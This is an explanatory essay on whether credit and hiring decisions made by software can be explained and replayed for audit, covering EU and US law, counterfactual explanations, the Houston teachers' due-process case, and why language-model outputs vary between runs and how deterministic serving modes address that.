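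The judgment does not specify what companies must store. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping records of automated decisions, and it generally forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. A company therefore has to justify keeping a full trace, but if it keeps too little, it may be unable to explain what it actually applied to reach a decision.

### Logs and explanations under the EU's AI Act

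The EU's AI Act of 2024 generally classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The provider and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires.

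Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for credit or hiring, so a log without seeds or intermediate results might comply. The six-month retention period is also short compared with the 25 months in Regulation B. Providers must also keep technical documentation, including information on software versions, for ten years. This could help an auditor identify the model, but not what it did with one application.

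Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to have the organisation that made a decision explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it is mainly useful for decisions outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. If a loan officer refuses the applicant after looking at her score of 612, Article 86 could entitle her to an explanation even though a person made the final choice.

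The EU has deferred the high-risk duties for credit and hiring to December 2, 2027. The European Commission's November 2025 draft of the deferral covers the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, which contain the rules on logs. Under that wording, Article 86 is not deferred, because it is in Chapter IX, and it has applied since August 2, 2026, the act's general starting date. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the deferred part. The wording therefore also allows a lender to argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then.

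### Job applicants in the United States

No general federal law requires a private employer to tell applicants why it rejected them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, sex and other characteristics, but does not require anything like an adverse action notice. In a discrimination suit, an employer may have to state a legitimate reason for the rejection, but only after the applicant has produced some evidence of discrimination.

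The exceptions are narrow. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a background report from an outside company must first give her a copy. She can then correct errors but does not learn how the employer weighed the report. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to give notice that they will use an automated tool, but not to give reasons for the result. Public employers must also respect due process, which Houston teachers invoked to challenge a secret scoring formula.

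Federal rules require private employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year after the record is made or the decision is taken, whichever is later. If someone files a discrimination charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over. California requires four years, and since October 2025 its rules have expressly covered data from automated decision systems, including a system's inputs, its outputs and the data used to customise it for the employer. These records are closer to a trace than anything Regulation B requires, though employers do not have to show that a second run would give the same score.

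For applicants elsewhere, a lawsuit may be the only way to find out how the software judged them. The best-known example is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that employers using its tools had rejected him more than 100 times. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for his age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. People aged 40 and over could join if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and its software had not recommended them. Workday had told the court that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected in that period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

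The case matters for auditing because each side can demand evidence from the other during discovery. In July 2025 the court ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Federal procedure lets parties demand relevant material in proportion to the needs of the case, and "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic records. In a case like this, parties could demand scores, customers' settings, model versions and internal bias tests, although a judge can restrict who sees trade secrets.

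Discovery can only produce records that still exist. Courts can penalise a company that loses electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, but not one that lawfully deleted the data before then. Since the claims go back to 2020 and federal rules usually require employers to keep records for only one year, some employers may have been entitled to discard the records that would show what happened to a particular applicant.

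### Bank supervisors and generative AI

Bank supervisors also issue guidance on managing models. For 15 years the main text was a letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that they test models before use, monitor them afterwards, keep an inventory and document what they do. These practices check a model's general performance, and the guidance does not recommend that banks be able to replay the decision to refuse one customer.

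SR 26-2 is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to work out suitable controls for themselves. A bank that uses a language model to refuse credit must still comply with Regulation B, which requires it to give the applicant accurate reasons.

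The guidance does not count "deterministic" rule-based programs as models if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. One example would be a program that rejects every application without a signature. The scorecard that produced 612 is also deterministic, but it is still a model if the lender used statistics to set the points.

### Do these laws require determinism?

The law requires true reasons for credit decisions and for automated decisions under the GDPR. None of these laws states that verifying a reason requires repeating the computation, or that only a deterministic system repeats reliably. Those are engineering claims, which engineers and vendors sometimes combine with the legal requirement to infer that lenders and employers must use deterministic software.

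Regulation B allows loan officers to decide by judgment, so an officer might refuse an application on Monday that he would have approved on Friday. The lender must give the reasons the officer actually had, but does not have to show that he would decide the same way again. A program whose output varies between runs can meet the same standard if the lender records what it did in the run that produced the decision.

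The AI Act comes somewhat closer, since Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But a system can be consistently accurate and still give the same applicant different answers on different runs. Zhou and colleagues' definition of auditability, which includes reproducibility, is a research standard that is stricter than these legal texts.

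Determinism would not settle every legal question about reasons either. If the lender approves a few applicants at random from a band just below the cutoff, it can use the recorded seed to prove that this applicant lost the draw, but it is less clear what reason the adverse action notice should give. Her credit utilisation helped put her in the band, but other people in the band got a card. The commentary on notices does not address this case.

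The inference is strongest when a lender puts off working out its reasons. Regulation B lets it send a refusal first and give the reasons only if the applicant asks, so it may not have to give them until 90 days after the notice. Unless the lender stored the reasons on the day of the refusal, it may have to run the model again to find them. Those reasons will be true only if the new run follows the same path as the old one.

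## Why does explaining one decision depend on recomputing it?

The case for recomputing a decision, as a lender with no stored reasons would have to do, goes roughly like this:

1. The lender owes the applicant an account of what produced her own result.
2. To call something a reason for that result is to say that the result would have been different without it.
3. To check such a statement, someone has to run the same decision rule on altered inputs.
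4. If the rule, the data or a random draw has changed since the decision, the new run explains a different decision.

The argument works well for the credit card applicant who scored 612 against a cutoff of 620, but objections in other cases limit how much it can prove.

### What it means to call something a reason

The lender could tell the applicant that it considers payment history, credit utilisation and length of credit history. But it considers the same factors for the people it approves, so this doesn't explain why it rejected her. She needs to know how her score of 612 led to the rejection.

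Suppose the lender says that her utilisation counted against her. This implies that she would have done better with lower utilisation. That is true here, because at 30% she would earn 125 points instead of 110, score 627 and get the card. If the scorecard gave 110 points for every level of utilisation, the lender would be wrong to name utilisation as a reason.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people explanations in this form. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have offered him one at £45,000. In general, a score came out as it did because certain variables had certain values, and it would have been different if those values had been different "and all other variables had remained constant". They borrow the idea of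 a closest possible world from philosophers such as David Lewis, and look for the smallest change that would have produced the result the person wanted. The European Court of Justice suggested something similar for CK, the Austrian woman who lost a phone contract.

"Without it" can mean more than one thing, though. If the lender deletes the applicant's utilisation, her score could fall to 502 because she gets no points for it, or the rule for missing values could supply another figure. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 a regional court in Bayreuth ordered a German credit bureau to disclose what a person's score would have been without each piece of data. To calculate such a score, a bureau has to decide what replaces the missing item.

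A decision can also have two reasons that are each enough alone. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and the applicant has one. Neither lower utilisation nor a record without bankruptcy would have got her the card on its own, so a test that changes one factor at a time finds no reason for the refusal. The test can instead change both together, or measure the effect on the score as well as on the decision. Wachter and colleagues' definition allows for both approaches, but someone then has to run several altered applications.

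Many counterfactuals are often true at once. Bauer and colleagues describe an applicant with a score of 640 who could pass 700 by earning 60,000 instead of 40,000, or by cutting his credit utilisation from 85% to 30%. They warn that a bank can pick the counterfactuals that put the responsibility on the applicant and leave out one that would reveal an illegal pattern. Applicants are better off if they, or an auditor acting for them, can test other inputs on the model instead of only reading the bank's selection.

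### Which model has to answer

For a scorecard, anyone with the points table can answer such questions by hand. For a trained model, a program has to search for the answer. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered record x′ that minimises

λ(f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the person's real record, f_w is the model with its learned weights w, y′ is the desired score and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. For d they suggest adding up the change in each variable, divided by how much that variable typically varies, which tends to produce answers that change only one or two things. They tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. The network had 941 weights, too many for a student to make sense of, but the result for one student fitted in a sentence: with an entrance exam score of 34 instead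 of 39, the network would have predicted an average grade.

Training a model means adjusting its weights, w, to fit past data. The search for a counterfactual keeps w fixed and adjusts the applicant's data, x′, instead. If the lender has retrained the model since the refusal, w is different, and the search finds an x′ that would have led to approval under the new model rather than the one used for the refusal.

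Suppose the lender in the scorecard example revises its table after the refusal, so that 30% utilisation now earns only 115 points. The applicant asks whether lower utilisation would have got her the card. Using the revised table, the lender calculates a score of 617 and wrongly says no. The table in use when she was refused would have given her 627, which was enough for approval. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a company must either compute counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model it used.

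The old model is the wrong one to use if the applicant wants advice for next time. Suppose she spends six months bringing her utilisation down to 30%, and meanwhile the lender raises the cutoff to 630. Her new score of 627 is still too low, so the advice has failed, although the explanation of her first refusal remains correct. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) describes how such advice becomes outdated as companies update their models. Applicants can also cause the change themselves. In an example from *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), if many job applicants adopt tools that raise their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, a retrained model will no longer treat that activity as a sign of programming ability.

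One response is to give people more demanding advice that leaves a margin for future changes. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) tested this on 39 datasets in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. They found that safer advice pushed people towards the behaviour of the majority and tended to widen the gap between groups in how much they had to change. They would prefer the lender to share the burden by training several equally good models and deploying the one that honours the most past advice. If each candidate has a probability p of approving a particular person, the chance that at least one of k candidates does so is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or 87.5% for three candidates with p at 50%. However, the lender has to use one model for everybody, and in the experiments even the best candidate sometimes failed to honour some of the past advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could also guarantee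 by contract that an applicant who meets the stated condition within a certain time will get the credit, even if the model has changed.

### When a record made at the time is enough

A lender that uses a scorecard can largely rely on its record of what happened instead of rerunning the decision. If it stored the points table, an auditor can also answer any "what if" question about the applicant. If it stored only the subtotals, the auditor can see that utilisation earned her 110 points but not what 30% utilisation would have earned.

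A large model has no such table. The lender could still calculate some counterfactuals on the day of the decision and store them. For a model with 20 inputs, each with five possible levels, changing one input at a time takes only 80 runs. But the inputs can be combined in 5²⁰ ways, about 95 trillion, and the applicant's question may depend on a fact that nobody knew at the time. She might discover that a card issuer left out her credit limit and that a loan she had repaid still appeared as open, and want to know what her score would have been with both errors corrected. The stored results would include that combination only by luck, but the lender could calculate it with one run of an archived model.

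The log is also the lender's own account of what it did. *Accountable Algorithms* points out that however much an organisation discloses about a rule, people can still wonder whether it used that rule in their case. In 2017, an American court had to decide whether people should be expected to take such an account on trust.

### The Houston teachers

From 2011 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS, which divided each teacher's raw score by its standard error and sorted the results into five ratings, the lowest for results below −2. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

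The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* explains why the teachers could not check their scores. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and did not show it even to the district, which never verified the scores. The district conceded that a teacher could not replicate her own score. The teachers' expert could not replicate the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

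Each teacher's score also depended on the other teachers' scores. If the district corrected the data for one teacher, it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and the new run might change other teachers' results. The judge concluded that no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind all of them. A lender that approves the best-scoring 40% of each month's applicants would likewise need the files of everyone who applied that month to reproduce one refusal.

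The judge relied on a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. When they wanted the samples tested independently, the samples no longer existed. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could cross-examine its director. An appeals court held that this was not enough, because the laboratory's results were the only meaningful evidence against them and they could not test those results. The Houston judge found the teachers in the same position.

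The district had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge refused it on the claim that the district had denied the teachers procedural due process, the constitutional right to a meaningful chance to contest the loss of their jobs. He ruled for the district on every other claim, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. For the surviving claim, he defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method from the right data. Whether that method measured good teaching was a separate question, and the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" for that purpose. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, and wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

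The district settled the case before trial in October 2017 and paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017). It had ended its contract with SAS the year before. The settlement bars the district from dismissing a teacher over a value-added score that the teacher cannot independently test or challenge, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from AFT, the national teachers' union.

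The opinion supports the argument well, but it is a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and other courts do not have to follow it. Due process also binds only public bodies, so a private lender does not owe it to the credit card applicant.

### Lotteries and loan officers

Explaining one decision by a random system requires a replay, because the system's probabilities don't explain why people with the same odds got different results. The lender that approves a few applicants at random from the band between 600 and 619, say one in twenty, could tell the applicant that she had a 5% chance, but so did the people in the band who got a card. Her result differed from theirs because the random number generator produced, say, 0.73 for her when she needed a number below 0.05. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that people who lose out in a partly random process may suspect that an official singled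 them out on a whim. The lender cannot settle that suspicion by quoting the odds, but it can do so with a record of the draw if it can show that it did not choose the number.

The draw also has to stay fixed when someone asks a "what if" question. Suppose the applicant asks whether fewer recent credit inquiries would have helped. They would have raised her score to 618, which is still in the band. If the lender reruns the application with a new random number and she wins, it will look as if the inquiries were why she was denied the card, although only the draw made the difference. Rerunning it with the original 0.73 correctly shows that she would still have lost. For her next application, though, she needs to know the odds and that a score of 620 would take her out of the lottery.

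A harder objection is that Regulation B accepts a loan officer's reasons even though nobody can replay the officer's judgment, so it seems odd to demand more of software. One answer is that we accept less from people because we have no better way to check them. Human decision-makers' biases are hard to find, as *Accountable Algorithms* argues, whereas a company can declare a program's rules in advance and let others verify them afterwards. An applicant can also ask the officer what he would have decided at 30% utilisation. The officer may be mistaken or evasive, but the answer comes from the person who made the decision. The equivalent for software is to run it with that figure. And courts do not always accept what a witness says about an instrument's output, as the laboratory director's testimony in *Banks* shows.

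The objection is partly right. A decision can have acceptable reasons even if nobody can repeat it, so a rerun cannot be a condition for every explanation. But when software made the decision, a rerun is usually the best evidence of whether the stated reasons are correct, and a lender that makes a rerun impossible ought to offer equally good evidence.

### Can people use the explanation?

A replay may also reproduce the number 612 exactly without helping the applicant understand the decision. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that after-the-fact explanations can even give people a false sense of understanding and control. Companies could then shift responsibility onto the people affected. If the lender tells the applicant that she was denied the card because of high utilisation, she may blame her own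 spending when the cause was a credit limit missing from her file.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, published an experiment on how well explanations help people spot mistakes. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults, recruited online, to imagine being five different credit applicants. Participants had to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each application, and they earned money for correct answers.

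Two of the decisions were right and three were wrong. In one of the wrong decisions, the algorithm counted a debt collection account that the applicant never had. The other two had faulty logic. The algorithm refused one person with an income of £180,000 because of debt collection accounts alone, and it refused another without considering their income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the share of correct answers for the baseline and the difference from it, in percentage points, for the others.

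| | All data (baseline) | Factors used | Combined | Combined plus exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| False data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Participants easily found the false data whichever explanation they saw. They were much worse at noticing faulty logic, and those who saw the exact rule did worst, although they felt more confident than the baseline group. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. False data may be easier to find when there is less to read. The experiment was not designed to test either idea.

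The results come from one simplified algorithm and five invented cases. A decision counted as "wrong" if it did not match the researchers' own prediction of who would miss a payment. In the two cases with faulty logic, participants could only guess at that prediction. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment does not show whether explanations are better than no explanation, and none of the four explanations was a counterfactual.

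Even so, participants could catch the false debt collection account because they saw the data that the algorithm had actually used. If a lender reruns an application with a corrected file and explains that run, the explanation won't show the error. The results therefore suggest that a faithful replay helps an applicant find out whether the lender applied its rule to the right facts. It does much less to help her judge the rule itself, and the teachers in the Houston case also lost their challenge to the rule.

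### How exact does a rerun have to be?

The Houston district argued that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to replicate their scores "down to the last decimal point". The judge replied that SAS calculated the scores to two decimal places, and that an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. A teacher at −2.01 fell into the lowest category, while one at −1.99 did not. For a teacher at −3.5, a rerun that was off by a few hundredths would still have confirmed the rating.

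Each "what if" question has its own margin for rounding error, which depends on how far the resulting score is from the cutoff. At 30% utilisation, the credit card applicant is 7 points above the cutoff, which leaves plenty of room. If some other change took her score to 620.0001 in a model with fractional scores, an error of 0.001 could reverse the answer. A tiny error can also change which reason the lender names first when two factors lower an applicant's score by almost the same amount.

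The argument supports requiring that a rerun give the same decision for the same reasons, but not a general requirement that every bit of the output be identical. The air traffic controllers needed to know whether there was any cocaine, and a second laboratory could establish that without measuring exactly the same concentration.

A replay that matches the original to the last digit is good evidence that the auditor is using the right model, data and settings. If the replay differs in the fourth decimal place, someone has to show that the difference comes from rounding and not from a slightly different model. A lender may well choose a deterministic system to avoid that dispute, but it could also avoid much of the dispute by recording the random numbers that a nondeterministic system used.

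Determinism alone would not have helped the teachers. The judge did not find that SAS's software gave different answers on different runs. Even if it produced the same score for each teacher every time, they still could not have checked it.

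## Why can the same application get two different answers?

A lender that reruns an old application may get a different result even if nobody has made a mistake or tampered with anything. Scorecards and tree ensembles, however, normally give exactly the same result on frozen inputs. If one of them gives a new answer, the auditor can look for a change in the data, the model or the settings.

Language models are harder to audit because they can give different answers to the same application. For example, a lender's model might refuse an applicant in the morning and approve her in the afternoon. The cause could be a changed document or something less obvious, such as the number of other people using the server at that moment.

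### Changed text and changed models

The model may have received different text each time. Many systems search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. If two passages are equally relevant, the search software may return them in either order, which changes the prompt. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, prevented this by breaking ties with fixed rules, such as sorting by the passages' identification numbers.

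A prompt can also change without anyone editing it. The standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 model inserts the current date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that when their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the outputs differed between processors that would otherwise have agreed. The differences looked like a hardware problem until they held the date constant. An auditor who replays an application a year later will have the same problem unless the lender kept the full prompt, including the parts that software added.

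The provider may also have updated the model. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested language models on invented hiring, lending and medical cases in June and August 2026. In August, their software let them choose a tier of model but not a fixed version, and did not report which version had answered. Even if the model stays the same, the software that runs it can change. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a September 2025 report in which Anthropic traced anomalies in the output of its Claude model to an error in how the sampling code was compiled. The error affected only certain batch sizes.

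### Temperature

A language model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with probabilities based on the tokens' scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours high scores. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the only plausible tokens are "refuse", with a score of 2, and "approve", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses the same application 73% of the time and approves it 27% of the time. The probability of refusal rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 99.3% at 0.2. At zero, the software skips the random choice and takes the token with the highest score.

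Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness, but some variation remains. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models judged the same material repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Recording the seed doesn't fully solve the problem either. It makes the random choice reproducible, but small differences in arithmetic can still change the scores and therefore the result.

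### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives this example:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

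1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The computer does not keep enough digits of such a large number to register an extra 0.1, so the 0.1 is lost. If the two large numbers cancel first, the 0.1 remains. Eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals when added in random orders.

Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them could decide a credit application. Suppose an applicant needs a score of 620 to get a card, and the computer calculates her score by adding 619, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, keeping three significant digits at each step. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 619.4, which it rounds to 619. The same thing happens with the other two small numbers, so her score is 619 and she is rejected. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.2, and the total of 620.2 rounds to 620, so she gets the card.

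Many language models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Some stages of the calculation use more digits, but not all of them do. Producing a single token can take billions of additions.

### How other people's requests affect the answer

A program that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. Rounding can therefore give the same application two different answers only if something changes the order.

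One common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds each core's result to a running total as it arrives, an operation called an atomic addition. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the variation in language models to atomic additions, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation. Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results to the last bit. A language model normally uses no atomic additions when it computes the next token. They do affect the results of some other systems, such as the graph networks that banks use to detect fraud.

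According to He, the main cause is that the number of requests on the server varies. A server processes requests in batches, which get larger when it is busy. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine their partial sums. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums. The order of addition for one person's application therefore depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

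The server is still deterministic in that the same set of simultaneous requests always gives the same outputs. But a lender that rents a model doesn't know what requests other customers sent at the same time, so it cannot recreate the same set of requests. The Houston teachers had a similar problem, because nobody could reproduce one teacher's score without the data on all the others.

He measured the effect by giving a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but the model then had different words to continue from.

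The solution is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. For matrix multiplication, He used a single GPU program, or kernel, for all batch sizes, which reduced speed by about 20%. For attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, he fixed the size of the pieces that the software splits a sum into, so a sum over 1,000 items always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these changes, all 1,000 texts were identical.

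A server can also change the order of addition by processing a long application in several chunks, or by reusing stored calculations from an earlier prompt that began with the same instructions, as a lender's prompts usually would. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these effects on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. With its default settings and a small Llama model, the scores for the next token were bit-for-bit identical in 177 of 296 comparisons when only the batch changed, and in 3 of 14 when only the reuse of stored calculations changed.

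### From a rounding error to a different text

A rounding error changes the next token only if the two best candidates have almost equal scores, just as it changes a scored decision only near the cutoff. Cooper and colleagues found that for about 1% of tokens, the best candidate's score was less than 0.1 above the runner-up's, which made it at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. Switching to another type of GPU typically changed this gap by 0.063, enough to put the runner-up ahead in some of these cases.

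A long text gives the model many chances to diverge. If each token has a probability p of flipping, the probability that a text of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

Cooper and colleagues' measurements imply that each token has very roughly a 0.3% chance of differing when the type of GPU changes. A 300-token refusal letter would then differ 59% of the time, but a one-token decision would differ only 0.3% of the time. These are averages, and the risk is higher for an applicant with a borderline case.

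The number of GPUs can also change the output. Zhou and colleagues gave three small language models 100 invented reports of suspicious transactions at temperature zero, running each model ten times on one, two and four GPUs. The output never changed when the number of GPUs was fixed, but 14–18% of outputs differed between set-ups, because dividing the work among more GPUs changes the order of addition. The names and other details that the models extracted still overlapped by at least 96% on average. The identical outputs within each set-up also count against the survey's explanation that cores finish in a random order, since this should have produced differences there too.

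In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues found larger effects in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, again with no random sampling. One DeepSeek model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens. Cooper and colleagues report that the variation in accuracy occurred on a mathematics test, AIME 2024. The test has only 30 problems, so 9% is two or three of them.

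Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits but does all calculations in 32 bits. This makes the rounding errors much smaller, so they rarely change a token. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, between 31% and 100% of problems in tests by Cooper and colleagues produced different texts on at least two of three types of GPU. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%, but could not guarantee identical texts because the order of addition still varied. When Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order for most of the calculation, only one problem in 12 tests still produced different texts, and its final answer was the same. Differences between GPUs matter to a lender that replaces its GPUs before an auditor asks about an old decision.

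### When different text means a different decision

Most differences in wording do not change the outcome. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two language models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, under three levels of server load. One model's text changed on 790 problems (60%), but its final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). The other model's text changed on 484 problems and its answer on 16. The first model's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the changes in individual answers were barely visible in the average.

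These were problems with one correct answer, which the models usually found. Credit and hiring decisions may be less stable because many applicants are borderline. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the remaining instability at temperature zero was concentrated in a few cases. GPT-4.1-mini was consistent on 22 of 29 questions but had a flip rate of 50% on one. A borderline applicant therefore can't infer much about her own risk from an average flip rate.

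Morla and colleagues submitted identical hiring and lending profiles more than once to Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, through software that set the temperature itself. Their figures from one set of runs in August 2026 imply that the scores from six calls about the same job candidate would typically span almost 11 points on a 100-point scale. For loan applicants, six calls would span nearly one of the five interest-rate tiers, so the same applicant could be approved twice but at different rates. A small Llama model running locally at temperature zero was much steadier, and in some tests it gave the same score on every repeat. But in a separate check at temperature zero, three identical requests to a local model led to two different actions.

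Khatchadourian and Franco's study of financial tasks is harder to interpret. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing client summaries and turning questions into database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, or 480 runs in total. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

| Model | Questions about reports | Client summaries | Database queries |
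|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The results do not establish their conclusion that large models are inconsistent by design and therefore unsuitable for regulated finance. He's model was almost twice as large as GPT-OSS 120B and became fully repeatable once he changed the kernels. Even a perfect result over 16 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 81%. The percentages also measure whether the text is identical, and two differently worded summaries may support the same decision.

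Decisions were very stable in other tests. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test in which 50 comparisons were sent twice to five commercially hosted models built to choose between options. Four models made the same choice both times in every comparison, and the fifth did so in 96% of them. Arithmetic differences also changed very few decisions in Zhang and Chu's experiment, where the model only scored two possible answers and wrote no long text in which small differences could build up. A lender that wants stable decisions can have a language model score the possible answers without writing out its reasoning first.

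### Deterministic modes and their cost

By late 2026, the two main open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, both offered a deterministic mode, which vLLM calls batch-invariant mode. Users turn on vLLM's version with one setting, and according to vLLM's *batch invariance* page it supports many recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors.

Neither mode is exact for every model. Qin and colleagues tested recent releases of both and counted how often the scores for the next token were bit-for-bit identical in different batches. They also tested their own program, Vosti, and proved mathematically that its output does not depend on batching or on the reuse of stored calculations. The table gives the number of matches in 296 comparisons. vLLM and SGLang used their default attention software.

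| Program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

A mismatch in this test may be far too small to change a decision, but a lender that promises exact reruns should still test the mode with its own model and sampling method. Xin and colleagues found that with a fixed seed, SGLang's deterministic mode repeated its output when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling. When one of the other requests used a different method, the output changed in all 20 of their tests.

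The modes also slow the server down. In He's speed test, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with his first deterministic version and 42 seconds after he improved the attention step. On larger models spread over several GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its default, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures came from overloaded servers with growing queues. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations can cut the tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%.

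Newer methods add much less delay. Detent, the program that Xin and colleagues developed, keeps most of the fast kernels but stops the software from choosing among them according to the batch. On average, it took about 10% longer per token than the default settings. Its results repeat only on the same type of installation with the same settings, so an auditor would need matching equipment. For a lender, even the slower modes may be acceptable, because few applicants will mind waiting two seconds instead of one. The delay matters more to a provider that serves millions of requests and would have to buy more GPUs.

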